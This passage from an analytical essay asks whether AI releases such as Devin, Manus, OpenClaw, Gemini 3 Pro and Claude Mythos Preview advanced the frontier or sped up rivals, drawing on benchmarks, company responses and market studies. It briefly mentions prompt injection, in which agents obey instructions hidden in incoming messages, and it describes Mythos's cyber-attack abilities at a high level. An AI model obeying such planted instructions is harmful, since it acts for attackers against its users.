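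Meta's response was the most expensive and came late. On 29 December 2025 it announced it would buy Manus, which had by then moved its headquarters to Singapore. Press reports put the price at more than $2 billion. China's Ministry of Commerce said in January 2026 that it would examine whether the sale complied with export rules, and in April Chinese regulators reportedly prohibited the sale and told the companies to undo it. Even if the sale had stood, Meta would have gained a popular product and a team skilled at building agents, but not a better model than its own researchers could rent.

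### OpenClaw in early 2026

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. He called it Clawdbot until Anthropic objected that the name resembled "Claude". The program runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging services such as WhatsApp or Telegram. It keeps a record of earlier conversations by storing notes about its user in text files, and it starts up at regular intervals to check for tasks. Users can add instructions for new tasks, called "skills", and share them online.

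OpenClaw has no model of its own. Users connect it to one from Anthropic, OpenAI or another company, or to an open-weight model. Steinberger recommended Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released the same month as his program. OpenClaw spread very quickly in late January 2026, and by the end of the month it had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, where programmers use stars to bookmark projects they like.

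None of OpenClaw's parts was new. Coding agents could already run commands on a user's computer, and many assistants had some kind of memory. OpenClaw added access, since anyone with some technical skill could install it for free, and it could then reach the user's email, files and accounts at any hour. Large companies had been cautious about this because an agent that reads incoming messages may obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in them. OpenClaw's users accepted that danger, and that alone let it do some things that commercial agents could not.

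On 15 February 2026 Sam Altman announced that Steinberger was joining OpenAI to work on personal agents. OpenClaw would continue as an open-source project under a foundation, with OpenAI's support. Hiring one person is a small expense for OpenAI, but Altman also said he expected this kind of agent to become a core part of its products. Meta had courted Steinberger too, and in March it bought Moltbook, a social network that someone else had built for OpenClaw agents.

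Nvidia announced NemoClaw on 16 March. It installs OpenClaw together with Nvidia's own open-weight models and software that restricts what the agent can access. In China, Moonshot offered a hosted version called Kimi Claw in February, and MiniMax, Zhipu and Tencent followed with MaxClaw, AutoClaw and QClaw within about a month. As with Open-Sora, the names show which product the companies were responding to. Most of these products make OpenClaw easier to set up and increase use of the seller's own models.

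Anthropic's case is less clear. On 12 January, about two weeks before OpenClaw became famous, it launched Cowork, an agent that handles files and office tasks on the user's computer. In March it let users send instructions to Claude Code, its programming agent, through Telegram and Discord. That feature looks much more like a reaction to OpenClaw, and it needed no new model.

Steinberger had given the code away, so how quickly others copied it doesn't show how large his technical lead was. The fact that one programmer wrote the first version in his spare time is better evidence that the lead was small. But no large company had released the same thing, perhaps because large companies had more to lose if it went wrong.

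### The objection that a scaffold is a capability

All three gains may have been more than modest even though the underlying models did not improve, because users don't care where a capability comes from. If GPT-4 Turbo solves 1% of a set of problems alone and 12% with a scaffold, the scaffold lets people do something they could not do before. A developer worried about dangerous uses would have to count that gain too.

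The objection is correct, and it changes the verdict on Devin. The capability-based definition compares systems, and Devin was a large gain over the best earlier unassisted system, solving about seven times as many SWE-bench problems. The Epoch Capabilities Index would not have shown this gain because it scores models rather than systems.

| | Gain from the model | Gain from the scaffold | Gain from access |
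|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | Unknown, probably small | Large | Small until December 2024 |
| Manus | Small, from fine-tuned Qwen models | Moderate | Small until May 2025 |
| OpenClaw | None of its own | Small to moderate | Large |

By this accounting, Devin advanced the frontier in March 2024, but at first only privately and for the few people with access. When SWE-agent came out, the public could use something about as good. Manus advanced the frontier for general assistants somewhat, at least on GAIA. OpenClaw is more like ChatGPT, since both gave many more people an ability that specialists already had. No standard benchmark result shows how much more OpenClaw could do than earlier agents, so its place in the table is a judgement.

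But a gain from a scaffold doesn't last as long as a gain from a model. A rival may need months and many chips to match a better model, but can match a scaffold with a few good programmers and access to the same model. A scaffold can also contribute less as models improve, because better models can learn to do without its help. In July 2025 the Princeton team released a scaffold of only about 100 lines of code, which scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked, according to SWE-bench. Neubig and Wang reported in *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1* that the much more elaborate OpenHands had reached 53% on the same subset with an earlier model, a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

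This weakens the case for treating a scaffold's benchmark lead as equal to a model's lead of the same size when judging how far a company has moved ahead of its competitors. Scaffolds still matter, because a model needs some way to run commands, which the 100-line program supplied.

### Whether model development sped up

Nearly all the visible responses to these agents were other agents. OpenDevin, OpenManus, Coze Space, NemoClaw and the rest gave people new ways to use models that already existed or were in development. They brought agents to the public sooner, probably by a few weeks in Devin's case and by up to several months for some of the Chinese products that followed Manus and OpenClaw. A company can build such a product without changing how many researchers or chips it assigns to its next training run.

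Agents could still have sped up model development indirectly, for example by drawing attention to software engineering benchmarks. Ofir Press, who co-created SWE-bench, told Forward Future that people had been afraid to attempt the benchmark because it looked so hard. Interest grew once agents started solving some of its problems, and developers of leading models later advertised their SWE-bench scores. If Devin and SWE-agent persuaded these developers to train models for software engineering a few months earlier than planned, that would be a larger effect than all the copies together. But programming was already an obvious market before Devin, as Copilot's success had shown, and SWE-agent would have drawn attention to the benchmark without Devin.

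Another route is training data, because a scaffold with automatic tests can be used to train a model by rewarding attempts that pass. Cognition wrote in September 2024 that it used part of its internal benchmark this way. OpenAI had given it early access to o1 and asked for feedback, and replacing GPT-4o with o1 models raised the score of a simplified Devin. So at least one agent company was helping a model developer find out what its models were good for. OpenAI had many other testers, and how much it learned from Cognition is not public.

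Money is the third route, and possibly the largest for OpenClaw. An agent that works all day uses far more tokens than a person asking questions, and the company that runs the model charges for them. Manus and OpenClaw therefore brought Anthropic revenue that it could spend on research. But in April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting customers run OpenClaw on their flat-rate subscriptions and made them pay by usage, because heavy users were using more computing power than they paid for. For some months before that, some OpenClaw use took up chips that Anthropic could have used for something else.

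Manus probably sped up model development by almost no time, and Devin probably by a few weeks at most. OpenClaw is harder to judge because its effects on spending may take a year or more to appear. All three advanced the frontier for agent products under the effect-based definition, but none clearly advanced it for models.

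## Gemini 3 and Claude Mythos Preview: real gains that rivals answered

Devin, Manus and OpenClaw drew more response than their models could explain, while GPT-3 at first drew much less. But rivals do sometimes respond to how good a release is, as they did with OpenAI's o1, and a study of mismatches alone would miss this. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Mythos Preview may be two more examples. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI declared an emergency within two weeks. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but restricted access to it, and OpenAI released a model with similar cybersecurity skills 16 days later. Both gains were real, but OpenAI had other reasons for its emergency, and its April model was almost certainly already on the way.

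### How far Gemini 3 Pro moved the record

GPT-5 Pro had held the ECI record at 150.3 since 7 October. Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.1 after 42 days, according to Epoch AI. At 14 points a year, the expected step was

$$14\times\frac{42}{365}\approx 1.6\text{ points}$$

so the gain of 2.8 points was about 1.7 times what the trend implied. In an earlier edition of the index, Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro 154.0, which makes the gain 3.7 points and more than twice the expected step.

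Part of this gain made up for a slow autumn, when GPT-5 Pro had added only 0.3 points to the record in two months. Over the 103 days from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro, the trend implied a rise of 4.0 points, and the record rose by 3.1 in the later edition and 4.0 in the earlier one. Gemini 3 Pro was a large step over the previous model, but it only brought the public frontier roughly back to its trend.

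Gemini 3 Pro also came first on other tests. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) placed it three points above GPT-5.1 on the company's own index and called this Google's first lead, although Google had already led on the ECI for 16 days that spring. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* lists 31% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, against 18% for GPT-5 Pro, but 40% on GDPval, a test of professional tasks, where Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 43%. Gemini 3 Pro still clearly advanced the public frontier under the capability-based definition.

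### What OpenAI's code red ordered

On 1 December, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff, using the same term Google's managers had used in response to ChatGPT three years earlier. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) relayed The Information's account of the memo, in which Altman called it "a critical time for ChatGPT". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed the memo through its own unnamed sources.

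Altman wanted to improve ChatGPT's personalisation, image generation, speed and reliability, according to MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025). To free people for this work, he postponed advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and Pulse, a personal assistant. He also encouraged staff to change teams temporarily and set up a daily call to coordinate the work, according to SAN's *OpenAI declares ‘code red’ to improve ChatGPT as Google’s Gemini surges*.

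OpenAI postponed advertising while it was losing money and hoping to raise another $100 billion. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* mentions internal forecasts that the company needed about $200 billion in revenue by 2030 to become profitable. Because OpenAI needed the income it was giving up, the delay was a substantial competitive response rather than a show of activity.

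Most of the orders concerned the product, though. A faster and more personal chatbot can win users without being more capable, and taking people off agents may have slowed OpenAI's work on them. Fortune (2025) reported that the code red moved both staff and computing resources to ChatGPT, but the extra computing could have gone to quicker replies as easily as to larger training runs.

### Gemini's capability or its users?

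Google had been gaining users well before it had the best model. Gemini had 650 million monthly users in October 2025, and Edwards (2025) reported in *OpenAI CEO declares “code red” as Gemini gains 200 million users* that it had added 200 million in three months. According to SAN, the *Wall Street Journal* credited Nano Banana, Google's image generator, with the growth. Gemini 3 Pro came out in mid-November, too late to have caused any of it. Altman also made image generation a priority, which suggests that he was thinking about Nano Banana.

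ChatGPT was still well ahead, with 800 million weekly users. Gemini's figure was monthly, so it included people who used the app too rarely to be counted in most weeks, and ChatGPT's real lead was larger than the gap between the two figures. The worry was presumably how fast Gemini was growing.

OpenAI also had problems of its own making. It had already declared a "code orange", one level below red, over the quality of ChatGPT. According to Search Engine Land, users had found GPT-5 cold and overcautious when it launched in August. In the week before the code red, Altman had warned staff in another memo to expect "rough vibes" from Google's revival.

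The code red memo also contains good evidence that OpenAI was not short of capability. Altman wrote that the company would release a reasoning model the following week that beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. He was addressing anxious employees and had reason to sound confident, but GPT-5.2 Pro later scored 155.1 on the ECI, two points above Gemini 3 Pro. So Gemini 3 Pro advanced the public frontier, but it probably did not surpass the best model OpenAI had built and may not have advanced the private frontier at all.

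The launch probably did determine when OpenAI declared its code red. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* announced that the model was available in a range of products on the first day, including Search, as Goldman notes. Google could therefore offer a better model to billions of people who had never chosen a chatbot. Most likely, OpenAI was already worried about losing users and Gemini 3 made that worry urgent. Later in December, Altman said that the launch had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared and that he expected to end the code red in January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*.

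### Whether OpenAI brought GPT-5.2 forward

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* reported that the company had planned to launch later in the month but moved the date forward because of Google. A report on techyes says the same and gives a target date of 9 December, but adds that OpenAI's dates often shift for other reasons, such as server capacity. Both reports may rely on the same unnamed source.

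OpenAI executives told reporters that it would be wrong to see GPT-5.2 as a response to Gemini 3, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but was not why it came that week. "We don't turn around these models in just a week," she said, according to Fortune.

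Both accounts can be true, since a company can work on a model for many months and still change its launch date. Simo also had a motive to deny any hurry, because customers may take a rushed launch as a sign of poor testing. If OpenAI had planned to launch later in December, it moved the date by at most 20 days.

OpenAI's release dates don't show whether it launched GPT-5.2 early. GPT-5.2 came 28 days after GPT-5.1, which looks hasty, but GPT-5.4 also came 28 days after GPT-5.3 Codex the following spring. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that leading models stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks. Gemini 3 Pro's time at the top was shorter, which is consistent with either an early launch of GPT-5.2 or one that was due anyway.

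The code red could have sped up research if the extra staff and chips went into training later models. Between GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the ECI record rose by 6.6 points, compared with the 5.1 implied by the trend. That difference is well within the error of the individual scores, so it would be a mistake to attribute it to the code red. Gemini 3 Pro probably led OpenAI to release GPT-5.2 zero to three weeks early and barely sped up its research. Although the capability gain and OpenAI's response were both large, Gemini 3 Pro barely advanced the frontier under the effect-based definition.

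### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that proved unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic feared it would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. The company therefore kept the model off general sale and gave it to organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

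Anthropic (2026) called this arrangement Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Cisco and JPMorganChase, but also Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia, which develop AI models themselves. About 50 organisations had access at first, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more would join. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Willison (2026) thought the restriction sounded necessary but expected similar capabilities to spread soon.

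Calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good advertising, so outsiders needed to check the claim. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Public records are consistent with this. Bogaart and colleagues cite an Epoch AI finding that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 high- and critical-severity flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Some of the increase must have come from many organisations searching harder at the same time, but they did so because they had a tool that made searching worthwhile.

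### On trend or far ahead?

In its system card, the document that reports a model's test results, Anthropic (2026) described a "striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6, which it had released two months earlier. Anthropic also keeps its own version of the ECI, based on a different and probably larger set of benchmarks. According to a summary of the system card by hugobowne, scores on this index had been rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic placed the start of the speedup. The range is wide because Mythos is the last model in the series. A later start leaves fewer models after it, so the new rate depends more on Mythos alone.

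Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* interprets Anthropic's figures as showing about six months of progress in 2.2 months. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, wrote in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that there was no need to panic, because Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI.

Epoch AI had not published a score for Mythos. Marcus relied on a graph by the technology writer Ramez Naam. A reader of Todd's article pointed out that Naam had made the graph by converting Anthropic's internal scores to the ECI scale, and Todd accepted the correction. The alarming and reassuring readings were therefore based on the same data.

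They differ because they compare Mythos with different models. Anthropic's index covers only Anthropic's models, and the company had been behind. Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 on the public ECI in February. GPT-5.4 Pro then took the record to 158.6 in March, and by 7 April the trend implied a record of about 159.8. Adding six months of progress to Opus 4.6 gives roughly

$$155+14\times\frac{6}{12}=162\text{ points}$$

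That would have been a very large jump for Anthropic, but only about 2 points above the industry's trend, well within the range where Epoch expects new records to fall. The estimate is crude because the two indices use different tests, but it is at least plausible, since Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released two months later, scored 162.5.

The capability-based definition requires comparing Mythos with models from all companies. If Mythos scored near 162, it beat GPT-5.4 Pro by more than 3 points after 33 days, a period in which the trend implied a gain of 1.3 points. Like Gemini 3 Pro, it was a large step that landed fairly close to the trend line.

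Anthropic's general pace also probably had not changed. Its next model for ordinary customers, Claude Opus 4.7, came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and was close to the company's older trend. One commentator inferred from Mythos's price, about five times higher, that the model was much larger. If so, Anthropic had reached the gain sooner by spending more, which it could not repeat every two months.

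The results in cybersecurity were less ordinary. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures a time horizon like METR's, but for cybersecurity tasks and with 80% success instead of 50%. If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, it grows from $H_0$ to

$$H(t)=H_0\times2^{t/d}$$

after $t$ months. In November 2025 AISI put the doubling time at 8 months, which means growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

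AISI could not tell by how much, because Mythos solved all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt and AISI had none longer than 12 hours, measured by the time a human expert takes. Six tasks is also a small sample, and AISI had little data on how long people need for them. It did not know whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. A later version of Mythos was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks. But AISI had warned when it tested the first version that these networks have no active defenders, so success there does not show that a model could attack a well-defended network.

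Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index and also found a major advance. *How good is Mythos?*, by pointestimate, was more cautious and argued that some results were equally consistent with a model exactly on trend and one several months ahead.

| Measure | Comparison | Result for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal index | Anthropic's earlier models | About six months of progress in 2.2 months |
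| The same scores converted to the ECI scale | Leading models from all companies | Near the trend |
| AISI's cyber time horizon | Leading models from all companies | Well above the trend, by an unknown amount |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | Earlier models on about fifteen cyber benchmarks | A major advance |

The general and specialised results are consistent, because a 20-point jump in one field raises a simple average of ten fields by only 2 points. Marcus suggested that progress was uneven because the techniques behind Mythos probably work best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Finding software flaws is often such a task, because an attack on a test system either works or fails.

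Marcus was right that a leap in one field is not evidence of a leap in general intelligence. But the decision to restrict Mythos was about that one field, so a near-trend score on a general index was no reason to think the model was safe to sell.

### Which moves were responses?

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported AISI's finding that GPT-5.5 was about as capable of cyber attacks as Mythos Preview, and was the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks. OpenAI could not have trained such a model in response in so short a time. GPT-5.4 had come out 49 days before GPT-5.5, so the timing was not unusual for OpenAI either.

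AISI regards cyber skills as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working without help. OpenAI was already pursuing both and would have reached a similar level without hearing of Mythos. It could still have moved its launch by a few days because of Anthropic, but the order of the two announcements doesn't show that it did.

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April, one day after Anthropic's announcement, which was too soon for it to have been a response. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash followed on 19 May, but its ECI score of 154.4 was several points below the record, so it was not a response in capability, whatever the reason for its timing.

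Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia responded to Mythos in one documented way, by joining Glasswing. This committed them to using a competitor's model to find and fix flaws in their own software. It was a genuine response to the model's capability, but it does not speed up AI development. Mythos therefore fits the pattern of a large gain and a large response less neatly than Gemini 3 does. It advanced the private frontier, at least in cybersecurity, but whether it sped up its rivals remains unproven.

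### What limited access could achieve

Anthropic had kept the first Claude quiet in 2022, but it announced Mythos publicly. It published test results on the first day, and the launch partners included four companies that build their own models. Restricting access to Mythos did not hide its capability from competitors. They may have learned more than they would from a demo-only release such as Sora's preview, because a government institute tested Mythos independently and published its findings.

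Anthropic could hardly have avoided this, because it needed dozens of organisations to put staff on urgent software repairs, and they would want to know why. Asking only a few trusted partners would have kept the secret better but left most of the software unrepaired.

The restriction affected rivals in two other ways. They could not buy large numbers of Mythos's answers to train their own models on, as Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies of doing with Claude. They also did not lose ordinary customers to Mythos, because those customers couldn't buy it. OpenAI's code red was mainly about losing users, so a model that takes no users away should cause much less commercial alarm, even if engineers at rival companies study every published score.

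The restriction kept the capability scarce for only 16 days, until OpenAI publicly released a comparable model. That release did not automatically give attackers the same capability, because a developer can train a public model to refuse dangerous requests. Glasswing's partners also had a head start of more than 16 days, because they had begun work before the announcement, and any flaws they fixed in that time stay fixed whatever other companies release.

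By October 2026 Anthropic had turned the exception into a standing programme. Security professionals can now apply for one of three levels of access to models that block fewer of their requests than the ordinary versions do. The programme covers Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and future models, and Glasswing's members are moving into it.

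## What the cases have in common and where the definitions disagree

Fourteen releases between 2020 and 2026 drew very different responses from rivals, and the size of the capability gain explains only part of the difference.

| Release | Gain and measure | Access | Documented response | Evidence for a speed-up | Capability-based verdict | Effect-based verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | Large: 86.4% on LAMBADA, up from 68.0% | Limited API | Gopher at DeepMind, HyperCLOVA at Naver | Moderate | Yes | Probably yes, within two years |
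| ChatGPT (Nov 2022) | Small: benchmark scores close to existing GPT-3.5 models | Free to the public | Code red and a merger of laboratories at Google | Moderate | Barely | Probably yes |
| Gemini video (Dec 2023) | Modest: Gemini Ultra led by 2.6 points on MMMU | Video only | None known | None | Modestly | Probably not |
| Sora preview (Feb 2024) | Large: clips of a minute instead of seconds | A few testers | Open copies, possibly Kling | Weak | Private frontier only | Probably yes in video, uncertain overall |
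| Claude 3 Opus (Mar 2024) | Small: 0.3 to 1.1 ECI points | All customers | None clear | None | Barely | Probably not |
| Devin (Mar 2024) | Large: 13.86% on SWE-bench, up from 4.80% | Waiting list | OpenDevin, begun the same day | Weak | Yes, at first privately | Yes for agents, probably not for models |
| o1 (Sept–Dec 2024) | Large: 5.9 ECI points, then 6.8 | All customers | Reasoning models from five rivals | Moderate | Yes | Probably yes |
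| DeepSeek-V3 (Dec 2024) | None overall | Open weights | Little at first | Weak | Only among open-weight models | Uncertain |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Jan 2025) | None overall: about level with o1 | Free app, open weights | Free o3-mini, Open-R1, reported "war rooms" at Meta | Moderate for followers | Only among open-weight models | Probably yes, mainly for followers |
| Manus (Mar 2025) | Moderate: 86.5% on GAIA's easiest level, up from 74.3% | Invitation only | OpenManus, Chinese agents, Meta's attempted purchase | Weak | Somewhat, for agents | Yes for agents, probably not for models |
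| Gemini 3 Pro (Nov 2025) | Large: 2.8 ECI points, where the trend implied 1.6 | Public | Code red at OpenAI | Weak | Yes | Barely |
| OpenClaw (Nov 2025) | Small to moderate: no standard benchmark | Free download | OpenAI hired its author, Nvidia built NemoClaw | Weak | Uncertain | Yes for agents, uncertain for models |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Apr 2026) | Large in cybersecurity: AISI's tests | About 50 organisations | Four rivals joined Glasswing | None | Private frontier, at least in cybersecurity | Uncertain |
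| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | None overall: third on the Artificial Analysis index | Hosted at once, open weights 11 days later | Possibly earlier American launches | None | Only among open-weight models | Uncertain |

"Moderate" means rivals took costly steps they probably would not have taken so soon without the release. There is no strong evidence that any release sped up its rivals, because no rival has published a schedule or budget from before the release.

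The definitions disagree most about ChatGPT, R1 and Gemini 3 Pro. ChatGPT and R1 added little or nothing to the best capability on the market but probably sped up some rivals. Gemini 3 Pro was a clear capability gain, but OpenAI responded with an emergency effort that was mostly about improving ChatGPT as a product.

### Features that go with a large response

A large capability gain can provoke competitors by itself. OpenAI's o1 was expensive and drew little attention outside the field, yet five rivals offered reasoning models within 24 weeks. But a large gain isn't necessary. Google declared a code red over ChatGPT, which brought almost no gain in capability.

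Public access does not consistently explain the reactions. ChatGPT's advantage was that anyone could use it. Programmers already had nearly the same technology through OpenAI's API, and Google declared its emergency only after the public had it too. But customers could also use Claude 3 Opus from the first day, and no rival clearly changed its plans. Almost nobody could use Devin, but programmers began to copy it within hours.

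Low prices may have contributed to the reaction to R1, which was far cheaper than o1. Within days, OpenAI promised free users a reasoning model. But price can't explain the response to o1.

Both code reds came when a product threatened a large company's main business. Google feared for its search engine in 2022, and OpenAI feared losing ChatGPT users in 2025. Sora threatened Runway even more directly, because Runway sold little besides video generators, but there is no good evidence that Runway sped up in response. Perhaps Runway, as a small company with one product, was already working as fast as it could.

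Investors also seem to care about threats to revenue. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) looked at 31 companies around several news events about AI agents. On 24 February 2026, share prices fell most in the group whose revenue the technology threatened most directly. This result, which the paper treats as exploratory, concerns companies that sell older software services, not AI developers.

R1 also surprised people because few of them had heard of DeepSeek. But an unexpected developer was not enough to provoke a reaction, since DeepSeek had released V3 only 25 days earlier, when the company was even less well known, and most people ignored V3. This is the most informative comparison among the cases because the two releases shared a developer, a base model and a published training cost.

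Products that are easy to copy attract copies, as Manus did within about a day. This is nearly true by definition, and it is little help in predicting whether anyone will change a research budget. Any large technology company could also have built a model like GPT-3, but outsiders saw no rival of comparable size for at least six months.

In these cases, a threat to the main business best predicted an emergency at a large company, while the size of the gain looks more important for research. Neither conclusion is secure. Six yes-or-no features of a release can combine in $2^6=64$ ways, and 14 cases can cover fewer than a quarter of them. Several features also tend to occur together. ChatGPT was free, open to everyone, fairly easy to imitate and a threat to Google, so we can't tell from it which of these mattered.

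Hindsight makes the features look more predictive than they are. It was easy to call ChatGPT a threat to Google's search business after Google had declared an emergency, but before the launch even OpenAI's staff expected little from it.

### Why famous cases mislead

People remember many of these releases because somebody reacted to them, which can make a common feature look like a cause. Suppose 80 of 100 releases are public, and 10% of both public and non-public releases provoke rivals. Ten releases become famous for provoking rivals, and eight of them are public. A historian who studied only those ten might conclude that public access provokes rivals, although it makes no difference here.

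A release can also become famous for a large capability gain that no competitor responded to, which further distorts the apparent relationship between gains and responses. In a hypothetical set of 160 releases, a quarter bring a large gain and a quarter provoke a large response, with no connection between the two.

| | Large response | Small response |
|---|---|---|
| Large gain | 10 | 30 |
| Small gain | 30 | 90 |

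Nobody writes about the 90 releases with a small gain and a small response. Among the other 70, only 10 of the 40 large gains provoked a large response, compared with all 30 of the small gains, so large gains seem to make a large response less likely. Any collection of surprising cases, including these fourteen, probably understates how much capability matters because it also leaves out small gains that drew small responses.

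*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes a similar problem in its comparison of how five models reached the public. Five cases can illustrate differences in timing but cannot be used to estimate how common those differences are. A better sample would start from a list of releases compiled without regard to the reactions.

### Share prices around 65 releases

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) compiles such a list for the two years to March 2026. It has 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and 36 by other developers. The 36 include models that few people outside the field remember, such as IBM's Granite 3.0 and Databricks' DBRX. Only four of the fourteen cases are on the list: o1, DeepSeek-V3, R1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

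The study first estimates which American companies investors expect to gain when people use more AI. It uses data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 400 models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. Borri and colleagues combined the weekly growth in tokens, spending and users into one index, $\text{AI}_t$. They then estimated how each company's shares had moved with the index over the previous 13 weeks, allowing for movements in the whole market:

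$$\text{return}_{i,t}=\alpha_i+\beta_i\,\text{AI}_t+\gamma_i\,\text{market}_t+\varepsilon_{i,t}$$

A company with a high $\beta_i$ tends to do well in weeks when AI use grows quickly. The results below show how much the top fifth of all the companies, ranked by $\beta_i$, outperformed the bottom fifth from the day of each release to five trading days later. The $t$ value in brackets is the estimate divided by its standard error, and a value of about 2 is the usual threshold for statistical significance.

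| | 29 releases by the five leading developers | 36 releases by others |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 1.73% (t = 3.31) | 0.98% (t = 2.60) |
| Adjusted for five standard factors and momentum | 0.93% (t = 1.80) | 0.25% (t = 0.72) |

The adjustment removes returns that the companies would probably have earned anyway, for example because their shares were already rising. After this adjustment, the 95% interval for the leading developers runs from about −0.1% to 1.9%, so the effect may be zero. Adjusting for the five factors but not for momentum gives an estimate of 0.75%, with a $t$ value of only 1.39.

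Borri and colleagues describe the effect as concentrated in releases by the leading developers, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. The adjusted estimates for the two groups differ by 0.68 percentage points, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.62 if the groups are independent, so chance could easily explain it. Some of the movement also came before the releases, perhaps because news had leaked.

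The study groups releases by developer, so it does not test whether larger capability gains cause larger reactions. Its leading group includes Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small and fast model, but not xAI's much more ambitious Grok 4.

### Bond yields after open and closed releases

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied bonds instead of shares. If people expect AI to make them much richer, or to kill them, they have less reason to save, so long-term interest rates should rise. In 2025, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi had found that yields on long-term American government bonds instead fell around major releases. But almost all the models in their sample were closed, meaning the developers kept the weights private.

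Björkegren added open-weight models, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open releases between late 2022 and August 2025. He measured the change in yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after, relative to the general trend. The estimates for 30-year bonds are in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the releases had no effect.

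| Releases | Change in the 30-year yield | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 24 closed | −13 to −18 basis points | 0.01 or below |
| 23 open | +11 to +15 basis points | 0.04 to 0.08 |
| Difference | 27 to 30 basis points | below 0.01 |

When Björkegren pooled all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero. The original estimates had implied that AI releases in 2023 and 2024 lowered long-term yields by a total of 1.5 percentage points, which would be a very large drop from an average yield of about 4.25%. Most of that result depended on which releases were in the sample.

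The difference between open and closed releases remained in several checks, such as dropping pairs of releases and comparing the results with those for randomly chosen dates. The rise after open releases was less reliable and, in some checks, hard to distinguish from chance.

The long windows are a weakness because they overlap. Each covers 31 trading days, so 47 of them total 1,457 days in a period that had only about 700, and a typical day falls in two windows. Björkegren's method can separate the effects only by assuming that they simply add together.

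He also grouped the releases by two measures of capability: their scores on LMArena, where users choose between anonymous answers, and how far each model was from the best one at the time. Neither made a clear difference to yields. This is some evidence that the size of a capability gain does not predict market reactions well, though with so few releases he could have missed a moderate effect. LMArena scores may also be a poor measure of a model's economic importance.

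### What market reactions leave out

Neither study measures how fast rivals develop AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares during either study, so Taboga had to use futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges to include them in his work on Kimi K3. In the study by Borri and colleagues, AppLovin, which sells advertising software, was the company whose shares moved most closely with AI use. AMD, which makes AI chips, was among the companies whose shares tended to move the other way.

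Even a rival's share price is hard to interpret. It may fall because investors expect the company to lose customers, or because they expect it to spend more on research to keep them. Only the second would mean a speed-up. Meta's shares rose on the day Nvidia's fell, even though Meta was reportedly moving engineers into war rooms to study DeepSeek around that time.

Prices also respond only to surprises. If investors already expect a release to make Google double its research budget, the shares may not move on the day of the release. Bond yields are an even less direct measure, since they depend on inflation, government borrowing and much else.

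A more useful study would record how rivals' hiring, computing budgets and training schedules changed after every release. The companies have most of that information but little reason to publish it.

### Objections to the effect-based definition

If a release counts as advancing the frontier only when competitors speed up, then whether it counts depends on how competitors choose to respond. The same product could count in one market and not in another, otherwise identical one because a rival's managers panicked only in the first.

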